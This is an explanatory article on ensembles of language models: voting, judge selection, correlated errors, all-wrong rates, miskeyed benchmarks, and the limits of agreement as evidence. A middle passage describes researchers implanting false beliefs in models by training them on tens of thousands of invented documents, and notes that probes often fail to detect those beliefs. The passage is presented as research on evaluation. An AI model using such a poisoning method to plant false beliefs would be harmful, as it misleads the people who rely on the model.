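Identifying the best model requires an answer key, and the best model can change with the task. Among Kohli's judges, Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. For someone who doesn't know which models are more accurate, the right baseline is the panel's average member. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so voting gained 4.5 points over that baseline. The 15 models in the Colombian test averaged 74.6%, so voting gained almost 10 points. People usually have some idea which models are strong, so the fairest baseline is between the average member and the best one.

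Comparing a panel of different models with the same number of samples from one model gives more direct evidence that using different models helps. *LLMs as a Jury* made this comparison with four models from different families. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, panels of different models were 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate than panels of equally accurate copies. The competition has only 30 problems, so the largest gain is five problems.

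*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse panels with other panels of similar capability. By majority vote, the diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The differences were mostly small. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, diverse panels gave 0.9 more right answers and 0.9 fewer wrong ones per hundred questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per hundred, but also 1.2 fewer right ones, because they left more questions unanswered. That result is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer than to someone who needs an answer every time.

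### Selecting an answer instead of voting

A panel can also hand its answers to a judge that picks one. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, model how good this selection must be. Let M be the average quality of the members' answers, O the expected quality of the best answer on each item, and s the share of the gap between them that the selection captures. A random pick has s = 0 and a perfect one has s = 1. The result has quality

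M + s(O − M)

so the panel beats a single model of quality μ if s is greater than (μ − M)/(O − M). If an answer is simply right or wrong, O is the coverage.

In the Colombian test, M is 0.746, O is 0.984 and μ, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini, is 0.905. Selection would have to capture more than 67% of the gap between M and O to beat Gemini, and the majority vote captured 41%. If much of the coverage comes from guesses, a judge will need to know the law to do better.

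Maryanskyy and colleagues tested selection on 42 open-ended tasks, from debugging to writing policy. They compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus, and three judge models decided which was better. A win rate of 0.5 means the two were equally good. They then repeated the comparison with other judges, because the original judges had also selected the winning answers in some teams.

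| Team and method | Win rate | Win rate with other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro; judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| The same three models; members vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| The same three models; another model blends the answers | 0.179 | 0.312 |
| Three copies of Opus; judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku; judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |

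Selection did much better than voting or blending with the same three models, but the experiment does not show that diversity was the reason. If the judges preferred GPT-5.4's or Gemini's answers to those from Opus, always choosing that model's answers could have produced the same gain, and no team consisted of copies of either model. The win rates also measure what the judges preferred, which may differ from what was correct.

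The last row is surprising because Haiku is the weakest model in the study. Maryanskyy and colleagues suggest that Haiku helps because its errors differ from those of the other models, and that a good judge can ignore its bad answers. Haiku replaced GPT-5.4 in the team, so the comparison also reflects the loss of GPT-5.4. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

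### Choosing the members by their joint errors

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no questions, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models if the models' errors are independent. When errors are correlated, a slightly less accurate model may add more to the panel than a more accurate one. Their method starts with the most accurate model and repeatedly adds the one whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. To combine the panel's answers, they choose the verdict that was more often correct for the same pattern of votes in labelled data.

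On the medical questions, five models chosen by their joint errors had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. GPT-5-chat alone had an error rate of about 16.9%, so only the panel chosen by joint errors improved on it, by about half a percentage point. That panel included models from OpenAI, Alibaba, Moonshot and Google, whereas the five most accurate models were mainly from OpenAI.

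A rule that penalised models simply for giving similar answers chose much weaker panel members, including one with an accuracy of 66%, and the panel's error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. Two accurate models must often agree because both are often right, so penalising all agreement also penalises accuracy.

Panels eventually did worse as they grew. In a second test, on general exam questions, a panel of six chosen models had an error rate of 14.1%, but a panel of all thirteen had 17.1%. Thirteen yes-or-no votes can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 labelled examples for learning what each pattern meant.

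The best choice of panel members also depends on how their answers are used. In *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave the members' answers and reasoning to another model, which wrote the final answer. They chose five members from 40 combinations of model and prompt. Their most thorough method measured how much each candidate improved the final answers on 400 labelled questions.

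| Contributors | AIME | CLadder (causal reasoning) | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five most accurate | 37.7% | 77.7% | 74.6% |
| Chosen for disagreement | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Chosen for effect on final answers | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| All 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

Neither accuracy nor disagreement alone was a reliable guide to choosing contributors. Choosing them by their effect did about as well as using all 40, with an eighth as many answers to read. The selection took 16,000 calls to the model that wrote the final answers, so it is worthwhile only if the same panel is used many times. The large gaps on AIME also depend on Aya, the model that combined five sets of reasoning into one.

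### Why unanimous approval can be weaker evidence

When a panel of models judges claims, its members' errors may be more correlated on false claims than on true ones. A popular misconception can lead many models to accept the same false claim, while their reasons for rejecting true claims may have little in common. A single correlation calculated over all claims does not show this difference.

Suppose nine judges each accept 75% of true claims, independently of one another. Of the false claims, 5% are misconceptions that each judge accepts with probability 0.95, and each judge accepts the rest with probability 0.21. Overall, a judge accepts about 25% of false claims. If true and false claims are equally common, the probability that a claim is true is:

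| Judges accepting | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| 7 of 9 | 99% |
| 8 of 9 | 94% |
| 9 of 9 | 70% |

True claims rarely get all nine votes, because each judge rejects a quarter of them, but misconceptions often do. In this example, the error correlation over false claims is only 0.14, yet 3.2% of false claims get unanimous approval. If the correlation were zero, about three in a million would.

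Requiring unanimity would therefore be a poor rule here. It would accept 7.5% of true claims and 3.2% of false ones, whereas requiring seven votes would accept 60% of true claims and 5% of false ones. The reversal depends on how often the judges reject true claims. If each judge accepted 98% of true claims, nine votes would be stronger evidence than eight.

Li and Hai show that the same reversal can occur in the model with hidden scores when the latent correlation is higher for false claims. If the correlation is the same for both kinds of claim, each additional vote for a claim makes it more likely to be true. They measure the cost of requiring k votes by

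loss = share of true claims rejected + κ × share of false claims accepted

where κ is the ratio of false to true claims, multiplied by how much worse it is to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. If the two kinds of claim are equally common and accepting a false one is four times as costly, κ is 4. A higher κ never calls for a lower threshold.

They tested this on fact-checking, mathematical solutions with planted errors, programs with planted bugs, and common misconceptions. Their 28 models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all answering without extended reasoning. They estimated the models' error rates and correlations from half the items and used these estimates to choose thresholds for the other half. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.3 for a simple majority vote. It fell to 52.5 with thresholds that took the costs into account but assumed independent errors,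 and to 50.8 when the thresholds also allowed for correlation.

About four fifths of the improvement thus came from considering how serious each of the two kinds of mistake is. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but improved the results much less. Between models from different families, the average latent correlation was almost the same for true claims (0.58) as for false ones (0.60), although the two correlations differed considerably for some pairs of models.

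## Questions that every model gets wrong

A panel that returns one of its members' answers can be right only if at least one member is right. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of items on which every member is wrong, or one minus the panel's coverage. In *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, Chen (2026) uses β to set a limit on what combining models can achieve.

### The ceiling on choosing among answers

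On a share β of the items, every available answer is wrong, so a rule that returns one of them is wrong too, whichever it picks. On the remaining 1 − β, the rule can at best be right every time. Its accuracy is therefore at most

0 × β + 1 × (1 − β) = 1 − β

A rule that always found a right answer when there was one would reach this ceiling.

The ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes and judges that pick one of the answers. It also applies to routers, which choose a model for each question, and to cascades, which run a cheap model first and then a stronger one if the cheap model's confidence seems low.

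This limit does not apply to methods that can produce a new answer. Chen lists debate among the methods with this limit, but that is true only if the debate ends with one of the original answers. In the gem problem, one instance moved to 560, an answer that neither instance had given at first. A model that blends several reports can also write something that none of them contained. Averaging can even turn wrong answers into a right one, as when estimates of 8 and 12 average to the correct value of 10.

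The ceiling also limits the gain over the best single model. If that model has accuracy a, choosing among the panel's answers can add at most

(1 − a) − β

The largest possible gain from combining models is the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right. In the Colombian law test, Gemini, the best model, was wrong on 9.5% of the questions and all fifteen models were wrong on 1.6%, so the largest possible gain was 7.9 percentage points.

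### What pairwise correlation leaves out

For two models, the error rates p₁ and p₂ and the error correlation ρ fix the all-wrong rate exactly:

β = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to calculate β, the rate at which two models both accept a false claim. With error rates of 10% and 5%, β is 0.5% if the errors are independent. It rises to 5% at a correlation of 0.69, the highest these error rates allow.

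With three models, the error rates and correlations no longer determine β. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time. The table compares a case where the number of wrong models is always odd with one where it is always even. In each case, the four possible patterns are equally likely.

| | Odd number wrong | Even number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are wrong | A; B; C; all three | none; A and B; A and C; B and C |
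| Any given model is wrong | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any given pair is wrong together | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All-wrong rate β | 1/4 | 0 |
| Majority is right | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Ceiling 1 − β | 3/4 | 1 |

Each pair of models makes errors independently in both cases, because 1/4 = 1/2 × 1/2. All the correlations are therefore 0, and the formula for effective votes gives 3 both times. That formula describes the variance of an average, which depends only on pairs, and the number of wrong models has the same variance in both cases. But the all-wrong rate and the majority vote depend on how errors are distributed across all three models together.

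A low β doesn't guarantee a good vote either. When the number of wrong models is even, at least one model is always right, but the vote is right only 1/4 of the time, compared with its maximum of 3/4 when the number is odd.

The same problem arises in larger panels with more ordinary error rates. Suppose every model gets the same 2% of questions wrong, and each model independently gets 10% of the others wrong. Each model then has an error rate of 11.8%, and any two have an error correlation of 0.15. For ten models, β, the share of questions that all of them get wrong, is 2%. But the same error rate and correlation could also come from questions whose difficulty varies smoothly, with no group that every model is certain to get wrong. If difficulty follows a beta distribution, β for ten models is only about 0.02%.

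*LLMs as a Jury* uses the smooth version to predict how often four models will all give the same wrong answer, taking into account how often wrong models choose the same answer. The prediction matched the measured rate of 3.0% on GPQA, but on the olympiad problems in OlympiadBench it was 2.2%, compared with a measured rate of 4.0%. The two versions differ more as models are added. In the example above, their all-wrong rates differ by a factor of about 4.5 for four models and more than 100 for ten.

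### Sixty-seven models and seventeen questions

The direct way to find β is to give every model the same questions and calculate the fraction that all of them miss. Chen did this with 67 models from 21 providers. In June 2026, the count for MATH-500 was 17 of 330 questions, or β = 0.052. This was more than the pairwise correlations predicted, and the gap grew as Chen added models, as it would if there were a few questions that every model gets wrong.

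Chen then audited the 17 questions and reported in September that none was a real shared failure, which corrects the count to 0 of 330. Sixteen came from grading defects, with reference answers such as "x=5" or "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other came from a truncated answer.

After the audit, MATH-Hard, AIME, GPQA and a set of competitive programming problems had no question that every model got wrong. Some programming problems have several correct outputs and needed special checkers. On MMLU-Pro, when the models had to answer directly, there was one question out of 124 that they all missed, and human reviewers judged it ambiguous.

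Chen also asked GPQA questions without their options, which makes lucky guesses much less likely. The first release reported that every model failed the same 10 of 79 questions, but most of those 10 could not be answered without the options. Five judge models graded the answers to 54 questions that passed a screen for this problem. When a majority of judges decided, at least one model answered each question correctly. When all five had to accept an answer, every model failed the same 4 questions, so the result depends partly on how strict the grading is.

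β may be above zero even when the count is zero. If the true rate on questions like those in MATH-500 were 1.1%, about 2.6% of 330-question samples would still contain no question that every model gets wrong. The usual 95% interval therefore extends to about 1.1%, and for the 54 questions without options it extends to about 6.6%.

If every question on a multiple-choice test is answered correctly by at least one model in a large pool, lucky guesses may be part of the reason. Grading errors can also lower the count of questions that every model gets wrong, because a question is removed if the grader accepts even one wrong answer.

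### Why faulty keys collect among the all-wrong questions

Suppose 1% of the entries in an answer key are wrong and no model matches them. On the other questions, each model is independently wrong 10% of the time. The faulty entries then account for 9% of one model's recorded errors, 50% of the questions that two models both appear to miss, and 91% of those that three models all appear to miss. The share rises because each added model makes a shared real error less likely, while every model is marked wrong on the faulty entries.

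Miskeyed questions also make independent errors look correlated. In this example, the recorded errors of two models have a correlation of 0.08. If each model were wrong on only 1% of the properly keyed questions, the correlation would be 0.50, even with independent real errors. Some of the similarity that researchers find between the mistakes of very accurate models could therefore come from errors in the answer key.

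Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs used to test image classifiers. Guo compared the original labels of its 50,000 validation images with new labels that people had assigned independently. About 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in the main group got wrong.

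Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole set, f the share of images that defeat every classifier, and c the share of wrongly labelled images that do so. The share of wrong labels among the all-wrong images is then

πc/f

Guo's figures imply that for about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, all 66 classifiers were marked wrong, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. A search for hard images is meant to find those with one labelled object and a correct label, where no classifier names the object. Only 11% of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong were of this kind.

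These were image classifiers, and the percentages may differ for a panel of language models, but audits of questions for language models have found similar problems. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. On three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and exams, the physicists attributed 148 of 152 cases to the benchmark or the grader and four to the model. In one case, the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent expression √6P/18.

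The 152 cases were repeated failures by one model, so they show that faulty grading can also look like an error that resampling cannot remove. But after Ansari and colleagues excluded flawed questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol still failed all four attempts at about 9% of the remaining questions.

Running code against tests is an external check, but the tests can be wrong too. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a review of 138 programming problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular implementation details, so they rejected programs that worked. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in a later benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro,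 are broken.

### Telling a faulty key from a shared mistake

Sometimes reading the question is enough to see why every model got it wrong. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes a word problem about spotted puppies. The Bengali translation left out that one owner's 702 puppies were spotted. The answer key still gave 89% as the share of spotted puppies, although the translated text supported only 11%. All twelve models scored zero on this version. An automatic check had missed the fault because the translation contained the same numbers as the original.

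Other cases need an expert. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models missed the same 107 medical questions. One refers to a figure that is missing from the dataset. In another, every model chose to assess the patient and call for help, while the correct choice in the answer key is to check the pulse. The study recommends reviewing such questions but does not call them confirmed errors, because no independent clinician judged them.

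When models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, their agreement cannot establish that the key is wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), up to three models answered questions about images. On 134 questions, or 8.9%, every readable answer was the same option and differed from the key. But when two models were both wrong according to the key, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, so their agreement could come from a faulty key or from a tempting wrong answer.

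Checks by hand have found both faulty answer keys and genuine shared errors. The few suspect entries that Fortuna and Bertalanič could check were all faults in the key. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports that, of three GPQA questions checked, only one had independent support for a wrong key. In *LLMs as a Jury*, four models gave the same wrong answer on 6 of 198 GPQA questions, and four of the six remained genuine shared errors after inspection. These errors typically came from a habit that all the models shared, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit when the question called for another.

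Those four errors are compatible with Chen's count of zero on GPQA. Adding a model to a panel can only lower β or leave it unchanged, and in a much larger pool, a question drops out of the count if just one model knows or guesses the answer.

### Knowing which model is right

The best single model in Chen's pool was right on 98.8% of MATH-500 questions after the audit. Because β was zero, a perfect rule for choosing among the 67 models could have added only 1.2 percentage points. After accounting for the limited number of questions and for having picked the best model on the same data, Chen could not rule out a gain of up to 4.8 points.

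Faulty grading affects β and this possible gain differently. The possible gain is the best model's error rate minus β, so a question that the grader marks wrong for every model adds equally to both terms and cancels out. But if the grader rejects the best model's right answer and accepts the same answer from another model in a different format, the possible gain looks larger than it is.

On harder questions, more right answers are available, but simple rules often fail to find them. *LLMs as a Jury* took twelve answers per question from Qwen3-235B and compared two ways of choosing one. The first was a vote over the twelve, and the second used the most common answer among four different models that had each solved the problem once. The ceiling is the share of questions on which at least one of the twelve answers was right.

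| Benchmark | Vote over one model's answers | Agreement among four models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 43.8% | 46.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA | 33.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |

On AIME, agreement among the four models reached the ceiling, though the test has only 30 problems. On OlympiadBench, agreement closed about half of the gap between the vote and the ceiling, and on GPQA it closed only about an eighth. The GPQA ceiling is probably too high, since it may include lucky guesses.

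## What agreement can show without an answer key

Agreement among four models was a good guide to the right answer on AIME and a poor one on GPQA, but finding this out required an answer key. People often ask models questions that have no answer key. In those cases, people can still see how strongly the answers agree, but the models may agree because they are right or because they made the same error.

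### Why answers alone are not enough

Suppose someone can draw unlimited samples from any number of models but knows nothing else about an item. Drawing more samples will only improve their estimate of how often each model gives each answer.

A model can give the same distribution of answers no matter which answer is true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 invented documents that all treated a false claim as fact. One such claim was that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025. The model's original training data ended before then, so nothing in it contradicted the claim. If Indonesia really had withdrawn, training on the same documents would have produced the same model and the same distribution of answers.

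A rule that uses only the answers, such as a majority vote, must therefore return the same verdict in both worlds, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. A rule that chooses at random, returning "withdrew" with probability q, is right with probability q in one world and at most 1 − q in the other, so it is right no more than half the time in at least one of them.

The argument shows that no rule can work on every item, but a rule may still work on most. For example, a model's most common answer might be right on 90% of questions of a certain kind. That figure has to come from something other than the answers themselves, usually similar questions with an answer key.

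### How often strong agreement is wrong

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness for three sizes of GPT-4.1, a 2025 model family. In the study, 53 graduate students wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. Agreement is the share of the 50 samples with the most common answer. The table shows the results on GPQA.

| Model | Votes that were right | Votes with at least 80% agreement | Of those, wrong | Rank correlation of agreement with a right vote |
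|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

In every row, votes were correct more often when more of the samples agreed, but the relation was weak. GPT-4.1's samples agreed most often, yet its votes were wrong 52% of the time. Accepting only the votes where at least 80% of the samples agreed would have lowered that error rate to just 48%. The same filter worked better for GPT-4.1 mini, especially when the students asked the model to reason step by step.

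The correlations were higher on AIME, between 0.31 and 0.59. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that is guessing rarely gives the same answer repeatedly.

Many of the errors recurred under different prompts. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who tested GPT-4.1 got at least 80% agreement and at most 30% correct answers. Ding notes that a few GPQA questions look ambiguous or seem to have the wrong answer in the key, which would inflate these figures.

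Some of the agreement was on an option's letter rather than its content. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, which should make no difference to a model that can answer them reliably. The most common answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Shuffling can expose unreliable answers without an answer key, but an answer that stays the same can still be wrong.

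A smaller check covered three Claude models, with ten samples for each of the 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The corresponding error rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 20%. Agreement between models from different companies did not rule out errors either. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from their preferences for particular letters. These error rates come from hard questions and mostly from models that do not reason at length, so they should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026.

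Agreement is more dependable for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the GPT-4.1 answers, stopping once the samples reached a consensus used 60% fewer samples with the same error rate. Stopping early only requires predicting the result of the full vote, and the distribution of the early answers contains the information needed to do that.

### Five rules for combining answers

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) looked for a rule that could identify the correct answer from model responses without an external check. They drew 25 samples per question at each of two temperatures from five open-weight models with 4 to 235 billion parameters. Besides majority vote, they tried choosing the answer with the highest stated confidence, weighting votes by stated confidence, and weighting votes by how popular the model predicted its answer would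 be.

The fifth rule, called Surprisingly Popular, picks the answer that is more common than respondents predicted. Suppose we ask a crowd whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% say yes and expect 95% of the crowd to agree with them. The other 20% know the truth and that the mistake is common, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for "yes" is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%, which leaves 8% for "no". Since 20% said no, that answer is more common than predicted, and the rule picks it.

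The rule can beat a majority vote because the predictions contain information that the votes lack. It needs a minority who know the answer and expect others to get it wrong. Samples from one model all draw on the same knowledge, so there is little reason to expect such a minority among them.

The table averages the results for the separate models at a temperature of 1.0. The 335 questions all had two possible answers.

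| Rule | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ (reading) | Forecasts | Com2Sense (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 20% | 72% | 51% | 64% |
| Majority vote | 19% | 74% | 50% | 46% |
| Most confident answer | 16% | 72% | 52% | 48% |
| Weighted by confidence | 16% | 74% | 51% | 46% |
| Weighted by predicted popularity | 19% | 72% | 49% | 44% |
| Surprisingly Popular | 19% | 74% | 50% | 50% |

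No rule consistently beat a single sample, even with votes pooled from all five models, for 125 votes per question. Every rule did about as well as a coin toss on forecasts of events after the models' training data ended.

The large drops on Com2Sense are probably an artefact. A vote could lower accuracy that much only if many questions were close to a tie, but then the majority answer would often change between runs. It changed on only 1.5% of the Com2Sense questions when the temperature went from 0.7 to 1.0, so the single-sample figures and the votes may not come from the same set of answers.

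Humanity's Last Exam illustrates the impossibility argument in practice. Its compilers kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, so an accuracy far below 50% on yes-or-no questions is less surprising. Reversing the Surprisingly Popular rule would have given the right answer on 80% of these questions. An appendix reports large gains from the ordinary rule here, but the results for the separate models show none. On BoolQ, reversing the rule would have lowered accuracy from 74% to about 26%. Knowing when to reverse it requires knowing how the questions were chosen, which cannot be determined from the answers.

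Majority voting gains most when wrong answers scatter over many values, as they do in mathematics. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call two-option questions the most favourable setting for such rules, but that is doubtful for majority voting. The models also answered most questions with a single word. With only 35 to 100 questions per set, a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. The results show that none of the five rules is reliable in general, but voting could still help in some cases.

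Another experiment used questions with no correct answer. The models received 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D after each. Some pairs of models still agreed more often than their preferences for particular letters would predict. The highest score was about 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If both models used the four letters equally often, that score would mean choosing the same letter 51% of the time instead of 25%. Shared knowledge cannot explain this agreement, though the experiment does not show how many errors on real questions have the same cause.

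### Reasoning and internal activity

A model's written solution can reveal a mistake that another vote for the same answer cannot. In the gem problem, a solution that halves the rubies can show the mistake behind 385.

Reasoning helps less when a model has learned something false. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, then instructed it to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. More reasoning did not consistently weaken the false beliefs. After training on documents saying that cakes should bake at 450°F, the model mentioned in one solution that 350°F was common advice but chose 450°F.

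A model's internal activity can also distinguish answers that look equally certain from its output alone. Tan and colleagues trained probes that did this for errors that models repeated in every sample, although the training required labelled examples.

Even that information has limits. When Slocum and colleagues applied an ordinary truth probe to the implanted claims, it mostly classified them as true and the facts they had replaced as false. The main exceptions were absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. A stricter probe, trained on both true and false implanted claims in Llama 3.1 8B, detected most of the false ones, but it missed all the false claims about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. No probe could tell the two worlds apart for the claim about Indonesia, because the same training produces the same internal activity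 in both.

Probes can also be trained without labels. One method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a feature of the internal activity that takes opposite values for a claim and its denial. Truth has this property, but so do other features, such as whether a character in the prompt agrees with the claim. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this and several other methods on Llama 3.1 8B in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy. Combining several predictors found without labels helped only partly, since they could all pick up something other than truth.

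### When two models accept the same false claim

When one model checks another, a disagreement can prompt a review, but a false claim that both accept goes unnoticed. Gorbett and colleagues call this false agreement. Its rate is the two models' all-wrong rate on false claims, so we can use the formula already given for β, which comes from the definition of covariance.

Let E₁ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define E₂ in the same way for the second model. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both accept the claim, so its average is the false-agreement rate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

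false agreement = p₁p₂ + cov(E₁, E₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and covariance is the correlation times both standard deviations. Therefore

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the error correlation over false claims. With error rates of 10% and 5% and a correlation of 0.3, the second term adds about 2% to the 0.5% from independent errors, for a total of 2.5%. The second model then accepts about a quarter of the first model's mistakes, compared with a twentieth if the errors were independent.

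Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement for 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, using both the models' yes-or-no verdicts, given without reasoning, and probes trained to classify claims as true or false. After adjusting for the rate of yes answers from each, false agreement was 13.3% for the verdicts and 9.1% for one kind of probe. The probes had less false agreement because they were more accurate, though their errors were at least as correlated as the verdicts' errors.

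Pairing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. With the same kind of probe, it lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement on the second kind of probe was 8.4% for both same-family and cross-family pairs.

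A lower correlation helps so little because it leaves the p₁p₂ term in the formula unchanged. If both error rates are 20%, that term is 4%, and cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the model from the other family has an error rate of 25%, false agreement at the lower correlation is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs and datasets in the study, so measuring a pair's joint errors is much more informative than knowing which families the models come from.

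### A lower limit from contradictions

Logic can expose some shared errors without an answer key. For example, exactly one of the claims "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is. The share of such pairs of claims for which both models accept both claims is a lower limit on the false-agreement rate.

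Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of contradictory claims, one true and one false, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. These contradictions show that the rate of false agreement is at least 6%, but the real rate is 10%. The contradictions miss the other four pairs because both models reject the true claim there, which makes their verdicts consistent.

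Gorbett and colleagues prove that verdicts without labels cannot give a better lower limit without assumptions about which claims are true. Their proof makes the impossibility argument precise. If both models accept only "larger", swapping which claim is true changes a shared error into a shared right answer without changing any verdict. The share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim is an upper limit, but it is too high to be useful. Its median was 71% to 94% for the models' verdicts, depending on the dataset, while false agreement was 2% to 33%.

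After the adjustment for how often models said yes, the lower limit accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement between their verdicts. The test could not detect the rest. A model that rarely contradicts itself produces a lower limit near zero even if it makes many mistakes, so a lack of contradictions is weak evidence of accuracy. The method also needs pairs of claims that cannot both be true. Otherwise, the calculation would count a model's correct acceptance of two true claims as an error.

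The lower limit does not identify the remaining shared errors. To find them, Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector on both models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error above a true claim that both models had accepted with probability 0.82 within a dataset, but about 0.64 on a new one. Such a detector therefore still needs labels from the kind of data it will be used on. A detector trained on the better model alone performed slightly better than the one trained on both.

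### What an external check adds

New evidence can distinguish between the two worlds when answers alone cannot. News reports about Indonesia would differ between them, so a model that searched the web would tend to answer differently in each. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues list retrieval, tools and running code among the ways around their negative result, because each adds information that polling lacks. The model must still judge what it finds, and the same page may mislead several models.

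Running code against a test leaves less to judgment. Suppose a chest holds diamonds, rubies and a third kind of gem that is twice as numerous as the rubies. A hundred programs each calculate the total from the number of diamonds and how many fewer rubies there are. For 50 diamonds and 10 fewer rubies, the right total is 50 + 40 + 80 = 170. A program that halves the number of rubies instead of doubling it returns 50 + 40 + 20 = 110 and fails the test. If 99 programs make this mistake and one is right, a vote returns 110, but the test still identifies the correct program.

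An external check can therefore select correct answers that are too rare to win a vote. A perfect check would raise accuracy to coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is correct. When Llama 3.2 1B answered competition problems, coverage was almost twice the accuracy of voting.

A test covers only the cases it includes. A program that always returns 170 passes this one, and so might a program that fails when the chest has no rubies. Running a program gives a result that does not depend on the model's judgment, but someone still has to work out the expected total. If the model that wrote the programs does this, it may misread the clause again and get 110, and the test would then reject the only correct program.

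A formal proof can cover every case. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write proofs in enough detail for a program called the kernel to check each step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function closely tied to how prime numbers are distributed. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge made the proof with Claude and that it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no human-readable paper.

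The proof passed its checks within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. The checks followed four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard:

- Does the formal statement match the conjecture? The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
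- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
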